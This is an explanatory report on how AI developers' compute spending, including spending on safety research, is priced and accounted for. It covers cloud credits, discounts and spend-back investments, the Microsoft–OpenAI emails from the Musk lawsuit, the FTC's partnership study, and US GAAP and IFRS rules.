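# Valuing cloud credits and discounted compute in AI developers' spending figures

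## Cloud credits, discounted compute and the prices one GPU-hour can carry

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent the specialised chips they use to train, study and run their models from other companies. The industry calls the computing power these chips provide "compute". Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. Safety compute is the compute that a developer says it uses for research or testing meant to make AI systems safe.

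A developer's announced spending on safety compute is a number of machine hours multiplied by a price, and readers who see only the total cannot tell which price was used. Suppose a safety team uses 1,000 hours on one type of chip, which has a published rate of $6 an hour and a privately negotiated rate of $2 (both prices are invented). The developer could honestly report the cost of the same experiments as either $6,000 or $2,000.

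An invoice is often not enough to establish what an AI developer's compute cost, although it would be in most industries. This is because the companies that sell compute to AI developers also invest in them, and developers get some of their compute through credits, special rates and share deals.

A GPU-hour, the usual unit of compute, is one AI chip used for one hour, so a thousand chips running for one hour and one chip running for a thousand hours both use 1,000 GPU-hours. A GPU is a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip Nvidia sells, but people also use the term loosely for Google's and Amazon's AI chips. Because chips differ greatly in speed, an hour on one is not equivalent to an hour on another. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for tracking how AI companies use their machines, proposes converting all hours into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents",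 named after an Nvidia chip, and having companies publish the conversion ratios. The prices compared below are all for the same machine, since a price per hour means little without knowing which chip it buys.

### Who the parties are

The developer builds the models. A cloud provider runs data centres and rents out the machines in them. A chip supplier sells processors to the cloud provider, or sometimes directly to the developer. An investor gives the developer money in return for shares or a promise of repayment.

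One company can have several of these roles at once. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are all among Anthropic's backers, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The first three rent out cloud machines, Nvidia sells chips, and Google and Amazon also design chips. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, describes a class of non-voting shares whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, which would make it its own provider for some of its hours.

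When two unrelated companies negotiate rent for a machine, the rent is the whole bargain, so it is some evidence of what the machine is worth to each of them. A provider that owns part of its customer may accept less for an hour of compute because it gains if the developer prospers, or because the developer has granted it something else, such as a share of revenue or priority access to new models. It could also charge more per hour and ask for fewer shares. The hourly price is then one term in a larger deal, and nobody can judge it without seeing the other terms.

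### Four forms of support

A cloud credit is a right to use a provider's services up to a stated dollar amount without paying cash. The provider bears the cost as the developer uses the credit, not when it is granted, and any balance that expires costs the provider nothing. The stated amount is therefore a face value. If the provider deducts usage at list price, a $1 million credit buys fewer hours than $1 million in cash would buy at a negotiated rate. Some credits are gifts, but a provider can also exchange them for shares. The developer then receives compute in kind, meaning that it obtains compute for something other than cash.

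A developer with a discounted rate still pays cash on every invoice, but less of it. The invoice doesn't show the discount, because it lists only what the developer owes and not what an unrelated customer would have owed. Not every discount is a form of support, either. A customer who commits to renting thousands of machines for three years spares the provider the risk of idle capacity, and the provider would cut its price for that customer whether or not it held shares in the company. The contract price alone doesn't show how much of a discount exceeds what such a commitment would earn anyway.

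A spend-back commitment is a developer's promise to spend part of an investment on the investor's own cloud. The investor pays cash for shares in the developer, often in instalments, and part of that cash returns over several years as the developer pays its cloud bills. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) calls this "circular spending". The same dollar can appear both as money the developer raised and as money it spent on compute.

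Money invested in an AI developer rarely returns neatly to the investor as payment for compute. According to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That commitment is twice the combined maximum of the two investments, so at least half of the money has to come from elsewhere. Nvidia does not run Azure, but Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia, so some of Nvidia's investment can return to it through Microsoft. Investments can also arrive in instalments. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion immediately and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Anyone estimating how much of a year's compute an investor "paid for" has to decide which of these dollars to match with which bills.

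Suppliers can also support a developer with notes and warrants. A note is a loan that the developer later repays in cash or, if the note is convertible, in its own shares. A supplier warrant gives a customer the right to buy the supplier's shares cheaply and is tied to the customer's purchases. For example, the developer might pay full price for its chips today and earn the right to a block of the supplier's stock once its orders pass some threshold. This amounts to a rebate in shares, and its value depends on a future stock price that neither side knows when they sign.

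Such instruments can produce large losses in a developer's accounts. Anthropic showed a loss of about $80 billion, which *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes to notes that the company had to revalue as its share price rose. Its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. None of the $80 billion was spent on compute, so anyone calculating a price per GPU-hour from Anthropic's total costs would have to exclude it first.

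### Six ways to price the same hour

A valuation basis is the kind of price someone uses to convert hours of compute into dollars. Four of the measures below are ordinary prices or costs. Cash paid and best alternative use are different kinds of measures, but people also use them when they ask what a piece of research cost.

| Measure | What it counts | What a reader learns from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
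| List price | The published price for a customer without a negotiated discount | What an outsider would pay to repeat the work |
| Contract price | The price this developer has agreed with its supplier | What the developer owes for the hour |
| Market price | The price at which unrelated parties currently rent comparable chips | What the hour would cost today with no partnership behind it |
| Owner's cost | Depreciation, power, buildings and operation | What it took to provide the hour |
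| Cash paid | Money that left the developer's account in the period | How far the work ran down the developer's funds |
| Best alternative use | The value of the best other thing the same hours could have done | What the developer gave up |

Anyone can look up the list price, but it overstates what a large developer with a negotiated rate pays.

A contract for compute need not state an hourly price. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage on Anthropic from the share-offering document of SpaceX, which rents out capacity in its Colossus data centres. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity grew, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Converting that monthly fee to a price per GPU-hour requires the number of chips, their type and the hours they spent doing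 useful work. In their worked example of a disclosure, Dean and Larsen set aside 7% of compute as idle to cover spare machines, downtime and new racks that have not started up. A developer that rents by the month pays for idle hours too, so each working hour costs more than the fee divided by all the hours rented.

Valuing compute at market price excludes the partnership's effect on the price, but it requires some guesswork about which deals are comparable. Renting a few dozen chips for a week is different from renting a hundred thousand networked chips for three years. Market prices also change, so a rate that was below the market when the parties signed can be above it two years later.

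Accountants use a related term, fair value, for the price that something would fetch in an orderly sale (not a fire sale) between market participants on a given date. Fair value also applies to things that have no hourly rate, including notes, warrants and the credits themselves. The fair value of a credit that expires soon or covers only some services may well be below its face value.

Owner's cost leaves out the owner's profit. It is the natural basis for a developer that runs its own data centres, since no supplier invoices it for that compute. But the figure is partly an estimate, because depreciation is usually a large part of it and depends on how many years the owner expects the chips to stay useful. An owner who assumes six years reports a lower hourly cost than one who assumes three for the same chip in the same data centre.

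The cash a developer pays can differ from all of these. A safety team that runs entirely on credits spends no cash, however many machines it uses. Long commitments have a similar effect. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases and owes much of that regardless of how much its customers use its models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). Under such a commitment, running one more safety experiment on an otherwise idle machine adds almost nothing to the bill, but it would be odd to conclude that safety research is free.

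Economists would instead value a GPU-hour by its best alternative use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer whose safety research competes for the same chips with paying customers and with capability research, the work that makes models stronger. Gan values extra safety compute by the services that customers lose. Anthropic gives the assumption of a shared pool some support. In its filing, as Gan quotes it, the company calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. If so, an hour used by the safety team is unavailable to a customer who wanted it.

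Anthropic's average revenue per hour of compute is a rough guide to what that customer would have paid. Kahn puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion and its cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, so on average an hour sold brought in several times its cost. That average probably overstates what the next hour would earn. Revenue also has to cover staff and the research behind the model, and the next customer may be willing to pay less than the last.

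The safety team may be displacing capability research, however, and no invoice records that. In Gan's model, customers lose a lot from slower capability research if they could take over the research machines once the research was finished, and much less if those machines would not suit them. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may end up holding leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Two machines with the same rent can therefore have very different alternative values. Unlike the other five measures, alternative value cannot be determined from any existing document.

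### Why safety compute is especially exposed

Compute for customers can be compared with the revenue it brings in, and Anthropic reports the cost of serving them separately. Kahn reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research and development in the first half of 2026, but this figure does not separate safety research from the rest.

Anthropic's published figure for safety is an estimate that the work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The 6% can't simply be applied to the $9.7 billion, because it covers one week, and the spending covers the six months that ended before that week began. The compute share would also match safety's share of spending only if the safety team's machines cost the same per unit of compute as everyone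 else's.

A supplier bills for a cluster or a month, and the developer then decides how to divide the bill among its teams. If the safety team works mainly on older chips, the developer can charge it the average rate for the whole fleet or the lower rate for those chips. The developer can also divide the cost of idle hours among its teams or charge it to the teams that reserved the machines.

public standard that would make it choose one way or the other.

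The split of hours between safety and capabilities is also uncertain. Dean and Larsen would count as capabilities compute any work that makes models even slightly more capable, including work that also helps safety. A developer could reasonably draw the line elsewhere and report a larger safety programme without changing how it uses its compute. Gan argues that safety research is hard to tell apart from capability research and can itself advance capability.

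Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that compute allocation become a public measure. One of its reasons, which Wheatley (2026) quotes in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". That seems right for compute measured in hours, because an auditor can count machines and read the logs of what ran on them. To verify spending in dollars, the auditor would also need the supply contract, the terms of any credits, and the share agreements signed alongside them.

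Dean and Larsen's scheme, which is still a proposal, would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours, sort the workloads by purpose and publish the split, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check it. The disclosure would not include any dollar figures.

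## What contracts, court exhibits and regulators reveal about the discounts

AI developers and cloud providers keep their supply contracts confidential. Most of what outsiders know about the prices comes from one lawsuit, one federal inquiry and a few leaks, and most of that concerns OpenAI.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit, is suing the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that OpenAI abandoned its original mission. The case has made public emails and draft terms from the years when OpenAI was looking for cheap compute. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support Musk's claims. That selection probably matters less for prices than for motives, since Musk's case doesn't depend on the cost of a GPU-hour. However, the document with the most detail on price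 is a non-binding term sheet, not the contract that followed it.

### Two clouds bid for OpenAI in 2016

OpenAI ran its early research on Amazon's cloud. According to an August 2016 Microsoft slide deck described by GeekWire, Amazon was giving OpenAI $50 million of computing for $10 million in committed funds, a discount of 80%. These figures are Microsoft's account of a competitor's contract, and GeekWire does not specify whether the $50 million was at list price. When OpenAI launched, it named Amazon's cloud division as a donor, so it may have regarded some of the discount as a gift.

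The contract was due for renewal that September, and Microsoft wanted OpenAI as a customer. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the released emails, includes Microsoft's term sheet. Microsoft offered compute with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years, a discount of 83%. The $10 million was also a minimum, so OpenAI would owe any unused part of it at the end of the term.

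Under the term sheet, OpenAI would not only pay Microsoft but also try out three Microsoft products, give feedback on them and "evangelize" them to other developers. The two companies would also issue a joint press release. Musk wrote back that the offer made him feel nauseous. He would have preferred Microsoft to donate spare computing time, with no contract. Altman replied that OpenAI had originally wanted that too, but "the team wanted more certainty that capacity will be available". Four days later Sam Teller, who worked for Musk, reported new terms: "a full $50m", no duty to promote anything, and a right for either side to leave at any time.

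These changes affected what the compute was worth, even where the dollar amounts stayed the same. Guaranteed capacity is worth more than spare computing time that the owner can withdraw. A duty to promote the supplier is a payment in kind, so the $10 million in the first draft was only part of the price. Microsoft's slide deck listed a "halo effect" for its new GPU service among the benefits of the deal, while Musk thought that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool was worth far more than $50 million. Microsoft still got some publicity that November, when OpenAI (2016) announced that Azure would be its primary cloud platform and wrote that Azure had "impressed us".

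PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes a later exhibit, an internal Microsoft email thread from 2017 and 2018, in which the list price was $1.15 per GPU-hour and OpenAI paid $0.24.

| Deal | Stated value | OpenAI's payment | Implied discount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, up for renewal in September 2016 | $50 million | $10 million | 80% |
| Microsoft's term sheet, September 2016 | $60 million | $10 million | 83% |
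| Microsoft, per GPU-hour | $1.15 | $0.24 | 79% |

The two Microsoft rows are slightly inconsistent. At $0.24 an hour, $10 million buys about 42 million GPU-hours, which would have cost $48 million at list price, not $60 million. The $60 million may have included services other than GPUs, at steeper discounts. The final contract may also have differed from the draft, although Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn't impressed by OpenAI's early work* also describes the deal as $60 million of computing for $10 million.

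Two rival clouds offered OpenAI discounts of around 80%, years before Microsoft first invested in the company. This suggests that a deep discount need not be a disguised investment. For a prestigious research customer that both clouds wanted, 20 cents on the dollar may have been close to the going rate.

### What the hours cost Microsoft

Brett Tanzer, a Microsoft executive, wrote in the thread that the company had projected a $15 million loss on the 2016 deal over three years, "given assumed usage profile". That projection is the thread's most useful evidence of what Microsoft gave up, which the list price and the contract price do not show.

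If Microsoft expected to receive $10 million and lose $15 million, it expected to spend $25 million to supply compute with a list price of $60 million. That is about 42 cents per dollar of list price, or $0.48 for a GPU-hour listed at $1.15. OpenAI paid about half of what the hour cost Microsoft, and the list price was more than twice that cost.

The donation is also smaller when valued at Microsoft's projected cost instead of list price. In late August 2016, GeekWire reports, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated "a $50 million compute donation" from Microsoft. That figure matches the $60 million list price minus the $10 million payment. Microsoft projected that the donation would cost it $15 million. The other $35 million was profit it would have made only if a customer had paid list price for all the compute, which OpenAI was never going to do.

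The $0.48 could easily be too low. It assumes that Microsoft's planners expected OpenAI to use the whole $60 million. If they expected it to use only $40 million, the same $25 million works out to about $0.72 an hour. Tanzer also did not list the costs behind the projection. A figure that included only power and operation would be much lower than one that included buying the machines. Tanzer added that OpenAI would use up its allowance in half the planned time.

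OpenAI had its own estimate of what it would cost to own machines. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then its research leader, wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that OpenAI should expand from 600 GPUs to 5,000. In the *OpenAI Email Archives* version, he put the upper bound at $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million for a year's operation. If the equipment lasts three years and the 4,400 extra GPUs run around the clock, that comes to $0.23–0.26 per GPU-hour, almost exactly what OpenAI was paying Microsoft.

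This comparison is rough, since Sutskever didn't name the chips and machines rarely run all the time. But it suggests why OpenAI might not have valued its Azure hours at $1.15 each. If it could own comparable machines for about $0.25 an hour, Microsoft's discount saved it much less than the list price implied.

### A request for $300 million

In August 2017 an OpenAI system beat a professional player at the video game Dota 2, and Altman asked Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, to support a harder version with teams of five. Altman wrote that it would take "something like $300M at Azure list prices", and that OpenAI could fund some of that but not much.

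At the 2016 deal's prices, OpenAI would have paid between $50 million and $63 million for this compute, depending on whether the estimate is based on the overall price of $10 million for $60 million of compute or on the hourly rates. Microsoft considered the effect on its gross margin, meaning its revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was willing to go ahead if the margin was neutral or the loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense, but he wrote that he wouldn't "take a complete bath to do it."

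After reviewing the numbers, Zander told colleagues that the deal would cost Microsoft about $150 million, which made it "a non-starter". This implies that the compute would cost Microsoft half its list price if OpenAI paid nothing, or two-thirds ($200 million) if OpenAI paid $50 million. Both shares are higher than the 42% implied by the 2016 projection. Musk had asked for 10,000 servers with the latest Nvidia chips, so the hardware was probably more expensive.

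Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes another of Zander's conditions. To make financial sense, the deal would have to bring Microsoft more than $500 million in extra revenue that it couldn't get more efficiently another way. Zander didn't show the calculation, but $500 million of sales would offset a $150 million loss if Microsoft kept 30 cents of each dollar.

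Altman treated the block of compute as a $300 million research budget, but it represented a $150 million loss for Microsoft's cloud division. If the old terms had continued, the bill for the same compute would perhaps have been $50 million.

Altman then made a smaller request, for another $35–50 million in Azure credits, and offered to share technology with Microsoft's Xbox division. Xbox was interested but wouldn't cover the cost. By January 2018 the executives were debating what Microsoft got in return for its discounts. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He also worried that OpenAI would leave for Amazon and disparage Azure. A discount might prevent that, but Scott doubted that it was worth the price. Microsoft turned down the Dota project, and OpenAI took it to Google.

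The size of the projected loss became public only when the email thread became trial evidence. The court had released a version of Zander's email before the trial, but GeekWire found the numbers blacked out. Readers of that version could tell that Microsoft thought the deal too expensive, but not by how much.

### Credits in place of discounts

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which had just set up a for-profit arm that could take investment. In return, Microsoft got exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote in an email that month that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money for Microsoft would come from Azure revenue.

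That revenue was slow to arrive. Using internal data from the following years, The Information's *Free Rent* reports that OpenAI "barely generated revenue as a customer of Azure". The deal had included so many Azure credits that OpenAI could train its models there practically for free. Someone estimating OpenAI's compute from its payments to Microsoft in those years would have concluded that it used very little.

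In March 2021, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in OpenAI, which neither company disclosed until January 2023. That month, Microsoft committed another $10 billion, bringing its total commitments to $13 billion. It is unknown how much of this money took the form of credits, or what hourly price Microsoft used to deduct OpenAI's usage from them. A billion dollars of credits buys nearly five times as many hours at the 2016 contract rate as at the 2016 list price.

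Michael Wetter, who leads Microsoft's corporate development, gave a much larger figure at the trial, testifying that the company's total spending related to OpenAI was "upwards of $100 billion". GeekWire reports that this includes Azure infrastructure, hosting costs and the $13 billion in investment commitments. The sum does not measure the cost of OpenAI's compute, because data centres last for years and can serve other customers. Some compute may also be counted twice, if the hosting costs include the cost of honouring credits and the $13 billion includes the credits themselves.

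### Cash for inference, credits for training

The clearest statement about who paid for OpenAI's research compute comes from a single anonymous source, quoted in AI News' *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article. The source, described as familiar with the matter, gave no figures but said that OpenAI's spending on training was mostly non-cash, covered by credits from Microsoft's investment. Spending on inference (running finished models to produce answers) was largely cash, according to the same source.

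More figures are available for cash spending. *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference and Its Revenue Share*, Zitron's newsletter article based on leaked documents, puts OpenAI's inference spending on Azure at $3.77 billion for 2024 and $8.67 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Zitron had no figures for training. According to The Decoder's *Leaked finances hint that OpenAI's inference may be swallowing its revenue*, nobody has officially confirmed the numbers. They also conflict with earlier press reports, which put OpenAI's cost of revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.5 billion, half of what Zitron's documents give for inference alone.

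A second leak, which covers research spending, comes from OpenAI's audited accounts. Zitron (2026) published the figures in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and says the Financial Times verified them. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, reports the same $34 billion total from the Financial Times. Microsoft accounted for $17.2 billion of OpenAI's costs in 2025, slightly more than half. Of that $17.2 billion, $10.59 billion was research and development and $6.05 billion was cost of revenue, roughly the cost of serving customers.

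The two leaks together suggest that OpenAI's research spending includes inference as well as training. Its spending on Azure inference had already reached $8.67 billion by September, yet for the whole year it recorded only $6.05 billion of its Microsoft charges as cost of revenue and less than $0.6 billion as sales and administrative expenses. If both sets of documents use the same definitions, at least $2 billion of inference must have been counted as research and development. This is plausible because researchers constantly run models to test them and to generate training data. But it leaves the anonymous source's account incomplete, because a safety team that tests finished models uses inference, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI would have paid for that with cash or credits.

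How much a developer appears to spend on safety could depend on whether credits pay for its research or its inference. In an invented example, a developer uses $100 million of research compute, paid for with credits, and $100 million of inference compute, paid for in cash. Its safety team uses a tenth of the research compute, which is 5% of all compute at face value but 0% of the cash spent on compute. If the same work were counted as inference and paid for in cash, it would appear in the cash figures, even though the team had done nothing differently.

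Research run on credits was free to OpenAI only if it could not have used the same credits for inference. If it could, each credit spent on an experiment meant paying cash for customer inference that the credit could have covered. No public document shows whether OpenAI could use the credits this way.

Credits also cannot have paid for OpenAI's research for long at the 2025 rate. If they came only out of Microsoft's $13 billion, and the accounts record them at face value, the whole amount would cover about 15 months of research and development charges at $10.59 billion a year. The credits would have run out sooner than that, because OpenAI had been drawing on Microsoft's investment since 2019. "Mostly non-cash" may therefore have been accurate in 2025 but out of date soon afterwards.

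The $17.2 billion is also a total of expenses rather than cash paid, although Zitron describes the amounts as payments. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.64 billion at the end of the year, and some of the rest may have been credits. Virtual Uncle, a website summarising the Financial Times' coverage, describes an adjusted 2025 loss of about $8 billion that excludes Microsoft's computing credits and other non-cash items. If that secondhand account is right, the audited costs include credits, but the website doesn't give their amount.

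Zitron's earlier documents show that OpenAI also paid Microsoft a share of its revenue on top of the hourly rate, $494 million in 2024 and $866 million in the first nine months of 2025. Including these payments would raise the inference bill for those periods by 13% and 10%, respectively. But Microsoft earned its share partly by investing in OpenAI, so counting all of it as payment for compute would overstate the price.

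### What the Federal Trade Commission found

Only a public authority has been able to compare several of these partnerships using the companies' internal documents. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, to hand over information about their deals, under a legal power that lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published the results in January 2025, based on documents submitted up to September 2024.

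The dollar amounts in the study are ones that the companies or the press had already made public.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

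Staff describe these spend-back commitments as "a large portion" of the investment. The reported commitment to spend with Google is larger than Google's investment, and the one with Amazon equals Amazon's first $4 billion. On these figures, both clouds could expect to get all of that money back as revenue. Staff concluded that the providers were, to a significant extent, investing by supplying compute.

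Internal documents suggested to FTC staff that investments and cloud contracts were linked, although at least one provider had argued publicly that its own were separate and negotiated by different teams. One provider listed a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership, so for that provider at least, the contract price was one term in a larger deal.

Another document shows that a provider considered what would happen if its partner ran out of money, and concluded that it could resell the machines to others or use them itself. Microsoft's executives had been much less comfortable in 2017 about filling data centres for OpenAI. A provider that is confident of finding other customers takes little risk by building for a developer, but it loses the rent another customer would have paid for each hour it gives away.

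Staff found that some of the discounts were "significantly larger" than certain publicly advertised ones, but advertised discounts are sometimes large already. Google, the study's example, offered any customer about 56% off certain GPU machines for a three-year commitment. That customer would pay $44 for compute with a list price of $100. As an illustration, a partner with the 80% discount OpenAI had in 2016 would pay $20, so at most $24 of the partner's $80 saving would come from the partnership. Large customers also negotiate private discounts, which the study did not examine, so staff said it was unclear how the partners' rates compared with those.

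Some of the compute, such as the supercomputer Microsoft built exclusively for OpenAI, had no list price to compare with. The developers also received help from the providers' engineers, which an ordinary customer might have had to pay for separately. When a rate per GPU-hour includes this help, the effective price of the compute is lower than the stated rate.

The study contains no hourly rates and doesn't match any discount to a developer. To protect trade secrets, staff combined or anonymised the companies' information and blacked out many names and amounts. Readers learn that "some discounts" were large or that "at least one" partnership had a certain term. They cannot tell whether Anthropic or OpenAI got the better price, which they would need to know to compare the two companies' spending on safety. Staff wrote that the study is not a formal economic analysis. It is good evidence that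 the discounts existed and that the companies linked them to investments, but it provides almost no evidence of their size.

### OpenAI's terms since October 2025

The companies have since revised the Microsoft agreement twice. In October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its profit-making arm, Microsoft received a 27% stake and OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure. This is about 19 times the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to invest, so OpenAI has to get most of the cash from customers and other investors. The negotiated rate therefore matters more to OpenAI than any remaining credits, but neither company has published that rate.

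Before tax, a $1 billion cut in OpenAI's bill would reduce Microsoft's revenue by $1 billion but leave OpenAI's shareholders $1 billion better off. Microsoft owns 27% of the shares, so its part of that gain would be about $270 million, and the discount would cost it roughly $730 million. This estimate doesn't show that Microsoft gave such a discount.

Zitron notes that the 2025 terms also spread OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft over a longer period without changing the total. Letting OpenAI pay later is also a form of support, and it would not show up in any price per hour.

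OpenAI and Microsoft ended their exclusive arrangement in 2026, according to Windows Central, and Microsoft stopped owing OpenAI a share of the revenue it earned from OpenAI's models. Earlier that year, Microsoft was reportedly considering a lawsuit over a $50 billion deal between OpenAI and Amazon. OpenAI already had deals with Oracle, Google and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. It therefore probably pays several contract prices at once, and the cost of its safety research depends partly on whose machines the researchers use.

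## How accounting rules record compute received as investment, discount or gift

A developer may pay for compute with cash, credits and shares, but its accounts show a single figure for the expense. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules that US companies use to calculate that figure, and numbers them by topic. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the accounts of companies that sell shares to the public. Companies in most other countries use International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS).

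Accounting rules usually base a developer's compute expense on what it gave up, not on the machines it used, so the same compute can produce different expenses depending on how the developer pays. In an invented example, a bundle of compute has a list price of $100 million, unrelated customers would rent it for $80 million, the developer's contract price is $60 million, and the owner spends $30 million to supply it.

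The table shows the entries for five ways of obtaining this bundle. Each entry has two equal sides, one for what the developer used or acquired and one for where it came from. Two cases need a further assumption: the provider that takes shares instead of cash asks for $70 million worth, because it can't easily sell them, and the supplier that adds warrants gives the developer $12 million worth.

| How the developer gets the bundle | It records | Matched by | US compute expense | Expense under IFRS |
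| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain discount | Compute expense $60m | Cash paid $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Credits in exchange for shares | Compute expense $70m | New shares $70m | $70m | $80m |
| Cash invested, then spent back | Cash received $60m, then compute expense $60m | New shares $60m, then cash paid $60m | $60m | $60m |
| Purchase with supplier warrants | Compute expense $48m and warrants $12m | Cash paid $60m | $48m | Probably $48m |
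| Gift to a nonprofit | Compute expense $80m | Donation income $80m | $80m | No specific standard |

Under US rules, the expense ranges from $48 million to $80 million. It does not equal the list price or the owner's cost in any of the five cases.

### Discounts and services in return

A developer that pays $60 million for the bundle records a $60 million expense. Its accounts don't show the $40 million it saved against the list price or the $20 million it saved against the market price.

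Subtopic 705-20, reproduced in Deloitte's *6.6 Consideration Payable to a Customer*, requires a customer to deduct cash and credits received from a supplier from the purchase price, with three exceptions. Two concern companies that resell the supplier's products, and the third applies when the customer gives the supplier a distinct good or service in return. If none of these applies, a developer that is billed $100 million and uses $40 million in credits from the provider records an expense of $60 million.

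That exception could matter for a deal like Microsoft's 2016 term sheet, under which OpenAI would have tested and promoted Microsoft's products. Suppose $10 million of the $40 million in credits pays for product testing that the provider could have bought from a company that isn't its customer. The developer then records $10 million of income and a compute expense of $70 million. If such testing normally sells for only $6 million, the other $4 million reduces the compute expense to $66 million. The developer's profit is the same in both cases, but its stated compute spending differs by $4 million.

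Promotion is less likely to qualify. Deloitte suggests considering whether the supplier would buy the advertising from a company that did not also buy its products. In Deloitte's examples, a mention in a shop's weekly circular fails this test, while advertisements in a national newspaper and on television pass it. A developer's praise for its cloud provider may reach a wide audience, but few providers would pay for such praise from a developer that was not a customer.

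The supplier and the customer can also record the same service differently. A supplier that cannot reasonably estimate the service's fair value must deduct its whole payment from revenue. The customer has no such exception and must estimate a selling price.

A customer accounting for a volume rebate has to forecast whether it will buy enough to earn it. According to PwC, the customer records the rebate once it is probable and can be reasonably estimated, and spreads it across the purchases. If a developer expects in January to earn a 10% rebate by December, it records its January compute hours at 10% less than it would if it were unsure.

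### Credits in exchange for shares

Topic 718 covers shares that a company gives to employees and, since a 2018 amendment, to outside suppliers of goods and services. The developer values the shares at the grant date, which RSM's *Substantial accounting changes for nonemployee share-based payments* (2018) defines as the date when the two sides reach an understanding of the key terms. It then recognises the cost as if it had paid cash, according to KPMG's *FASB simplifies the accounting for share-based payments to nonemployees*. The developer therefore records a $70 million expense for shares worth $70 million, whatever the compute's rental price.

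If the provider issues all the credits on the first day, the developer has in effect prepaid for compute, and the prepayment becomes an expense as researchers use it. If a tenth of the credits expire, the developer still bears a $7 million cost for compute that no experiment used.

The grant date matters because an AI developer's share price can rise quickly. Before the amendment, companies often had to keep revaluing the shares until the supplier had finished its work, as Deloitte's *FASB Simplifies the Accounting for Share-Based Payment Arrangements With Nonemployees* explains. If shares worth $70 million at the grant date tripled in value before then, the old rule could have raised the expense to as much as $210 million, while the current rule leaves it at $70 million.

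Under the international standard, IFRS 2, a company that pays a supplier in shares normally records the fair value of the goods or services on the date it receives them. The developer would record $80 million for the bundle, or $40 million if market rents halved before it used the credits. It would value the shares instead only if it could not reliably estimate the value of the compute, perhaps because the cluster was unlike anything on the market. It would then use the shares' value when it received the compute, not at the grant date.

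Equity Methods' *Nonemployee Awards Subject to ASC 718 after ASU 2018-07* describes the 2018 amendment as a welcome step toward IFRS. The amendment brought US rules closer to IFRS on which payments they cover, but two developers with identical deals can still report different expenses if one uses US rules and the other IFRS.

For a private developer, the $70 million is an estimate. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017) tells companies about to go public to be ready to explain why they valued their shares substantially below the offering price. This guidance concerns shares issued as compensation, but a low valuation would understate a compute expense in the same way.

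The developer might also issue shares for the machines themselves. In *Topic 5* (2023), a collection of answers to accounting questions, SEC staff say that when shareholders exchange assets for stock around the time of a company's first public offering, the company should normally record those assets at the shareholders' historical cost. Exceptions have been rare. A developer that received machines this way would base its depreciation on what the investor originally paid, less any depreciation so far, even if the machines had since become much more valuable.

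### Cash that returns to the investor

If a spend-back commitment covers the whole bundle, the developer records a sale of $60 million of new shares to the investor for cash and a separate compute expense of $60 million. Topic 718 does not apply because, as BDO explains, it excludes shares that effectively provide financing for the company issuing them.

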